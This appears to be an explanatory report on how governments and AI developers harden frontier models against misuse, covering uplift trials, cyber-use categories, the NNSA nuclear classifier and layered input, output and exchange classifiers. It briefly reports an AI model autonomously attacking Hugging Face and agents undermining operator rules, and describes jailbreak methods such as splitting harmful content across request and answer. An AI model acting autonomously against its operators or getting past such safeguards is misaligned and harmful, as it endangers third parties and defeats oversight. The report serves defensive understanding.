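# Hardening frontier language models against misuse: how governments and developers work together

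## What hardening against misuse means, and which government bodies take part

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, in reply to what a user types. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, including a good deal about how diseases spread, how toxic chemicals react and how software breaks. Hardening a model against misuse means making it more difficult for someone to use this knowledge to carry out a cyberattack, build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or cause some other serious harm, while keeping the model useful to everyone else.

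The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most of the defences. Since 2024, government institutes in the UK and the US have tested those defences and shared what they know about real threats. Most of this cooperation is voluntary, though in June 2026 the US government forced a released Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, offline.

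### Misuse, misbehaviour and theft

Misuse has a person behind it. Someone wants to do harm and asks the model for help, and the model complies.

A model can also do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a congressman described the episode that week as a loss of control. Filtering out malicious requests does little to prevent this kind of damage, because there may be no malicious request. The remedies are to limit what the model can reach, and to watch it and stop it. In October 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices address AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks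 in several steps) that act without instruction and undermine their operators' rules. The UK government's 2026 Budget similarly singles out rogue agents, setting aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate them, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

In a theft, an intruder copies the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The thief can then run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and account bans, and retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests. Theft can therefore lead to misuse, but the defence against it is computer and personnel security. Distillation is a borderline case, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities without copying its parameters. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports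 that in July 2026 the US administration was weighing sanctions against Chinese firms over alleged distillation.

### The basic terms

Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot must never give away the ending of a detective novel.

A *safeguard* is any measure that serves this aim, such as training the chatbot to decline, filtering its answers, watching for suspicious patterns of questions, or closing the accounts of persistent offenders. One common safeguard is a *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the questions or the answers and flags or blocks those that would reveal a culprit. A classifier can produce a *false positive*, which is a harmless request that a safeguard stops, such as a law student's question about the verdict in a real murder trial.

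A *jailbreak*, or bypass, is a way of using the chatbot that gets past its safeguards. A *narrow* jailbreak might reveal the murderer in one novel but not work for any other book. A *universal* jailbreak is a single method that reveals the ending of any novel the user names. The difference is important in practice because someone planning a real attack would usually need answers to many questions.

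To find jailbreaks before malicious users do, the developer can invite a *red team*, a group of people who attack the system with permission. In this example, they might be crime-fiction readers paid to extract endings. If the ordinary chatbot reveals no endings, the testers cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or the chatbot didn't know any. The developer may therefore also give them a *helpful-only* model, a version without refusal training that answers as fully as it can.

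*Uplift* is the difference a model makes to what a user can do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it as assistance beyond the person's existing knowledge. A stricter definition compares the model with everything else the person could use, such as a library or a search engine. If someone asks a model how a novel they haven't read ends, they get a lot of uplift by the looser definition but almost none by the stricter one, because they could find the ending with a web search. The stricter definition is the relevant one for misuse, because a malicious user will also have those other tools.

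### Why a model cannot simply be told to keep a secret

A language model has no known place where a secret can be kept behind a password, which is how an ordinary database protects one reliably. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model predicts text well, and what it learns about chemistry is spread across the same parameters that let it write a cover letter.

In a later round of training, the developer shows the model many example requests with the desired replies, which for dangerous requests are refusals. This changes the model's parameters so that it is likely to refuse requests that resemble the dangerous examples. A written instruction, such as "never reveal an ending", is more text for the model to process, and it also makes some replies more likely and others less. Neither the training nor the instruction installs a rule that the program must check before it answers.

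Training examples can cover only a tiny fraction of the messages a model could receive. Models read text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible messages of only 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any set of training examples. The model therefore has to generalise from the requests in its training to requests that nobody anticipated, and it will sometimes do so wrongly.

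Small error rates also add up. If a model failed at random to refuse one dangerous request in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in n requests would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n, or about 63% for a thousand requests. Real failures are not random in this way. Monitoring can catch an account with a thousand refused requests, which is a reason not to rely on refusal alone.

A test from October 2026 suggests that a model's recognition of risk can have little bearing on whether it refuses. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with the US government's testing centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both good and bad applications, and ran about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop reports that even when the models flagged a question as potentially dual-use, they answered it in most scenarios. Many of those answers may have been appropriate, since the questions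 are ambiguous by design. But Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, and they found no such relation. This is the company's own account of its results, but in it refusal looks more like a learned habit than a consistently applied rule.

Developers can sometimes leave part of the dangerous knowledge out of training, but much of it is ordinary science. Scale's research lead gave the example of synthesising a protein, where the same process can lead to a good material or a bad one. A model that knew nothing of the process would be unable to help chemists as well as malicious users.

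### What each side brings

Governments have classified intelligence about which groups are trying to build a weapon and where they have got stuck, which a developer cannot get by hiring virologists and security researchers. This intelligence matters for hardening because an answer that supplies a missing step is far more dangerous than one that repeats a textbook. Governments also employ people who have worked on such weapons or on stopping them. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

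Governments also claim a public mandate. Safeguards hinder people who have done nothing wrong, such as the blocked chemist, and the remaining risk falls partly on people who never use the model. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, argued more broadly late that year, in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, that elected governments should shape the technology's future. Despite this claim to a mandate, the UK institute has no regulatory power, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that no AI company has a legal duty to listen to the institute's US counterpart.

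Only developers can supply a version of their model without safeguards or explain how its filters fit together. They also see what their users ask, whereas outside testers see only their own attempts. Government testing therefore depends on what developers share. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But The Indian Express reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

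### The government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Besides misuse, its remit includes how chatbots sway political opinions and whether models behave differently when they are being tested. As of November 2026, its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that month.

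It is uncertain exactly how many people work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), and press figures run from about 100 to about 250. The Indian Express's figure of roughly 100 is probably too low, because AISI reports "over 100 technical staff" on its website, which leaves out non-technical employees.

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year, or some $88 million at the exchange rate implied in the New York Times report. Two comparisons with the US centre give similar figures. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British one, and Transformer puts AISI's at almost six times the roughly $15 million it counts for the US centre. All three sources imply a budget between $80 million and $90 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils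 Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million, but as a single sum, so its effect on the annual budget is not yet clear.

The US counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration established it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a shift from constraining the industry to focusing on American competitiveness and foreign threats, although work on cyber, biological and chemical misuse remained among its tasks. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial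 Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order covers exactly the same technologies as before. The office did most of its work on safeguards as CAISI, so this report uses that name below.

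CAISI negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST says that specialists from other agencies advise it through the TRAINS Taskforce. FedScoop reports that CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer gives $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Transformer says only that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would mean CAISI has fewer than about 33 people if AISI has 100, and fewer than about 83 if AISI has 250.

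The centre's independence is in doubt as well. Its director Collin Burns lost the post within days in April 2026, his successor Chris Fall resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. ABC also reported that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That seems true of its assessments of American models, but less so of its other work. The centre helped write the October guidance on rogue agents, and its NIST page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

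Three older US agencies contribute specialist expertise. AI safeguards are a small part of each agency's work, so its total staff and budget are a poor guide to how much effort it puts into safeguards.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it can see how hostile states conduct cyberattacks. Its Super Intelligence Security Center worked on the October guidance with CAISI.

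The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the third partner in that guidance, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services defend their systems, which are among the likely targets if someone uses a model for hacking.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the US nuclear arsenal. It is the clearest case of a government body with knowledge that a developer cannot acquire. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, so a company cannot lawfully compile its own reference answers to check whether a model's replies on the subject are accurate. The company needs cleared government experts to check them.

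## Deciding which uses to block

Governments' knowledge first becomes useful when a developer decides which requests its model should not answer. The developer has to identify an attacker and the harm that attacker might do, then test the model without safeguards to see whether it would help the attacker. The developer can sensibly write down which uses to forbid, monitor or allow only after taking these steps.

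### Naming the attacker and the harm

"Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test a model against. An amateur who wants to copy a known pathogen needs help with basic laboratory work, while a state weapons programme already employs people who can do that and would want help with something new.

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions, Claude Fable for the general public and Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of both treats help with known chemical or biological weapons and help with new ones as separate threats, each with its own threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones.

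Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the US Intelligence Community's threat assessment for that year as evidence that such attackers exist. The assessment lists several states as likely to have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

What counts as evidence also depends on the choice of attacker. If students make no progress in a laboratory with a model's help, that is some reassurance about CB-1 but almost none about CB-2, because a trained virologist can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer.

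### Uplift and its moving baseline

Developers run these tests with safeguards off. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, some newer models score lower on biology tests than older models in the same family only because of added safeguards that refuse risky tasks. Someone with a working jailbreak would regain access to the hidden ability.

A high score still doesn't establish uplift. Researchers can express uplift as a ratio of success rates. If 20 of 100 people complete a task with a model and the internet, and 10 of 100 complete it with the internet alone, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

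The comparison changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. An attacker would have gained a great deal if a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could. If a model finds the same flaw today, the attacker gains nothing, because every security scanner already detects it.

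A list of blocked uses therefore needs regular revision, and most revisions will loosen it. But uplift, though a good measure of what blocking one model would achieve, is a poor measure of the overall danger. If several companies release similar models within a few months, each can truthfully claim that its own adds little to the others, even though attackers as a group have become much more capable.

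### A laboratory trial with novices

On computer-based tests, models help beginners a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks and found that those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also did better than experts without them on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not using them to their full potential.

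Making a virus also takes manual skill, which a written test can't measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised controlled trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

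Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

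The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact gave an estimated ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

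This result contrasts with the written tests, where OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. That fits the finding that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

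*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, suggests that bad advice was also to blame. Before the bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the model group requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, which made bench skills look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

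Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The trial measured mid-2025 models, so it probably understates what current ones would add. The size of the gap is unclear, since better advice on a computer may not carry over fully to lab work.

Even a reliable uplift figure would not directly measure the risk of an attack, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters considered the possibility that a future repeat of the trial would find a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

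### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers had already tightened their safeguards before the trial's results came out. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The trial does not contradict them, because its interval leaves room for a substantial effect. Taking precautions against a danger that can't be ruled out also requires much less evidence than demonstrating that the danger exists.

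In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists the evidence as expert red-teaming, automated tests and an exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI specialists. None of this resembles a randomised laboratory trial, though the exercise is at least aimed at the kind of user who matters for CB-2.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the results of Anthropic's latest exercise, in which teams worked for up to 16 hours on research scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4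 days. However, no team's plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated the originality of minor variations.

He agrees that CB-2 was the wrong label for this model, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have triggered it. This is a serious weakness in the method. Without a figure fixed in advance, a company can reasonably judge that each modest improvement changes little, and never find a reason to stop. Outsiders also cannot check whether the company applied its own threshold correctly.

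On cyberattacks, thresholds explain even less about what a model will refuse. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than any of its earlier models but placed it in the lower category of cyber risk under its compliance framework. Anthropic still blocks many cyber requests in Fable 5.1, and only its list of uses shows which ones.

### Four categories of cyber use

When Fable 5 came back online after its suspension, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish. The categories refer repeatedly to exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a system, and to penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to check its defences.

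| Category | Why a use belongs there | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the potential harm is very high | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do this work, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
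| Low-risk dual use | The use tends towards defence | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | There is little or no chance of abuse | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

The boundaries depend partly on judgements about consequences. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as those for evading detection, but blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do so much damage. In the second category, a request from a hired tester can look identical to one from a criminal. The requests differ in who is asking and with whose permission, and a classifier can't reliably detect either from the text.

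Finding software flaws is the hardest case, because Anthropic put it in two categories. A company checking its own code and an intruder looking for a way in both want a list of weaknesses. Security researchers have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government agrees. Anthropic therefore let Fable 5 look for flaws that other widely available models could find, but the model's classifiers were supposed to block the search for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

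This rule follows from the definition of uplift but is difficult to apply. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so a classifier can only estimate the difficulty from the request. Under the rule, defenders also get no help with the flaws they are least likely to find by other means.

By September, Anthropic had changed which uses it blocks. It lets every user ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The company still redirects requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or scan compiled programs, which are in the form that computers run. Developers can more easily tell which of these tasks a request involves than how hard an undiscovered flaw is to find. The new rules may also favour defenders, who usually have their own source code, although anyone can read the source of open-source software.

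The original worry remains. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic relays an unnamed security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. Those bugs would have counted as high-uplift discoveries under the earlier rule. Letting the public search source code makes sense only if defenders will gain more from such discoveries than attackers will.

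### Turning nuclear secrets into usable criteria

For cyber uses, Anthropic could publish its categories and ask security researchers to criticise them. But the people who knew which questions about nuclear weapons were dangerous could not freely explain why.

The NNSA, the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The secure setting let government specialists ask questions they could not have put to an ordinary chatbot.

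After a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with the company. Anthropic's staff could then build a classifier from the indicators without seeing all the secrets behind them.

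Testing the classifier raised a second confidentiality problem. The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the two sides agreed to use artificial examples. Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate a larger set of more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

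The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2% as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, then harmful prompts must have made up about 73% of the test set, because 5.2% of 73% is 3.8%, the overall error rate. A set of 300 would then contain only about 80 harmless prompts. Zero errors on 80 harmless prompts is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to nearly 4%.

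Such a rate would matter a great deal because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag about 95 of the 100 real attempts and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic applied it to a share of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly identified these conversations as discussions of current affairs. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red team, which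 did not know it was running.

Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier works outside the laboratory, and it is encouraging. But the evidence from real traffic consists of examples, with no detection or error rates. Conversations the classifier missed are particularly hard to count, since nobody has a reason to review a conversation that wasn't flagged. The NNSA could verify that the labels on the artificial prompts agreed with expert judgement, which is a narrower finding but still valuable.

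### The cost of drawing the line broadly

In biology, a cautious line can seriously hinder people with legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. When the classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to a less capable Claude model, so the user still received an answer, but not from the model they had chosen. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over this rerouting.

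Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but nearly all of a biologist's sessions might trigger them.

Anthropic's defence is that dangerous and beneficial biology often involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

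In August, Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests that its classifier blocks. Anthropic says its staff consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. They then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should now be blocked far less often.

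With Fable 5.2 in November, biology blocks fell by about another 40% and cyber blocks by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Combined with the earlier reduction, this would put biology blocks at roughly 9% of their level at launch, though Anthropic may not have measured both reductions in the same way. Blocks can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or just more permissive. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the block counts alone cannot confirm this.

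The revisions do much less for professional scientists. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing and exploit writing for defenders. Anthropic instead offers both groups trusted access to Mythos, and it developed the programme for life scientists with the US government. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. It limits the programme to select institutions that already have service agreements with it, so a scientist without such an employer still faces the standard safeguards.

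## Building the layers of defence

No single safeguard reliably blocks the uses a developer has decided to prevent. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore combines several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth.

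Layering safeguards helps more when they fail on different requests. If two filters each miss one harmful request in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If they make exactly the same mistakes, together they still miss one in ten.

Developers can defend against misuse with five layers: checks on the account, a classifier that reads the request, the model's training to refuse, a classifier that reads the answer, and a later review of stored conversations.

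### Account checks

Before the model processes a request, the developer can check who the user is, for instance through payment details or identity documents. These checks keep out people the developer has already banned, unless they return under another name, and make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk. They also inconvenience honest users and give the developer more personal data to protect.

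Ordinary account checks establish very little about users. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended access for everyone. Bans don't deter well-organised groups for long. Anthropic says those who distil its models on an industrial scale often use thousands of fake accounts.

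An intruder can also use a genuine account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attempted misuse through a business customer's stolen login details. The intruder then benefits from whatever trust the customer has earned.

### The input classifier

The input classifier reads the request and can stop it before the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building one. The method starts with a set of written rules, or constitution, which gives it its name.

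The rules are written in ordinary language and cover both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted categories include listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. A classifier trained only on dangerous examples could easily learn to flag all chemistry.

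Next, a helpful-only model writes requests on every topic in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Other models translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, which teaches the classifier to respond to the meaning of a request more than its wording. Anthropic also generates new attacks automatically, and adds ordinary harmless text that it collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations.

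Finally, the developers train an existing language model on these examples until it can label new ones. When a threat changes, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards in this way in August 2026.

An input classifier uses computing time and blocks some harmless requests. Its main weakness is that it classifies each request before the model has answered, and some requests seem innocent until the model begins to respond.

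### Refusal training

If the input classifier lets a request through, the model may still decline it because of its refusal training. This layer adds almost nothing to the running cost, since the model has to process the request anyway. But it works poorly against people trying to get round it.

Sharma and colleagues tested refusal training with and without classifiers on a large set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, keeping only those that worked on a helpful-only model. Refusal training alone stopped 14% of them. Adding input and output classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

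They also took a sample of prompts from human red-teamers and added the layers one at a time. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model with no safeguards, 14% after refusal training, 2% with an input classifier as well, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is probably so low because the red-teamers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that they no longer asked for anything very harmful. This makes the sample a poor test of refusal training, but the results show that each classifier caught attacks that the earlier layers had missed.

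### The output classifier

Anthropic's output classifier estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold. Language models produce answers one token at a time, and users usually see the words as they appear. A classifier that waited for the whole answer would either delay it or act after the user had read it.

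To train the classifier, the developers give each example answer a label *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier produces a probability of harm, *p*ₜ, after each token *t* of an answer that is *T* tokens long. Training adjusts the classifier to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = λ · L_next + Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [ −*y* log *p*ₜ − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ) ]

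The term in square brackets is small when the probability is close to the correct label. Because the label applies to the whole answer, training rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer from its opening words. L_next penalises failure to predict the next token, which helps the classifier keep its general language ability, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

In use, the system cannot reverse a decision to stop an answer. During training, the developers therefore gradually replaced *p*ₜ with the highest probability so far. This trains the classifier to avoid confident mistakes near the beginning of a harmless answer, because a single one spoils the whole answer.

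The output classifier has to run throughout every answer, which takes a lot of compute. It also relies on the surrounding software to stop an answer once it is flagged. During the red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype, an implementation error led to one report of what seemed to be a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the system then displayed as many as 128 more tokens.

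### From the 2025 prototype to a usable system

The prototype was robust but impractical. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. No single report contained answers to all ten target questions about weapons, even at half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

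An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, produced the results of over 95% reported above. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused only about 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These figures shouldn't be combined with the red-team result, because the red team never attacked the improved version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons topics, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone.

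A system that sometimes fails can still be a serious obstacle to someone who needs many answers. The most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a weapon required 20 steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting the necessary answer at each, the chance of getting all 20 would be 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, but only as an illustration. Real attackers can try again, make do with partial answers or look elsewhere for the missing steps.

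### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing found a weakness in the 2025 design. One classifier saw only the request and the other only the answer, so a user could sometimes make each look harmless even though the two together were harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer in the context of the request.

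The bypasses that exploited this blind spot often made the model worse at its task. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attacker who got through would have received less reliable help. Cunningham and colleagues found this only slightly reassuring, because the loss of accuracy varied and new attacks might degrade the answers less.

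The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so the developers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheaper classifier can be oversensitive because a flag only sends the conversation to the exchange classifier and doesn't block anything.

They then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which uses calculations that the main model has already done. As a model produces each token, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

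*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*)

Here *a*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *w* and *b* are values the probe learns in training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Averaging the score over 16 tokens during training keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe.

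In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two scores count almost equally towards the decision. The combination did better than either alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, which makes combining the two more useful.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious bypasses per 1,000 red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
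|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
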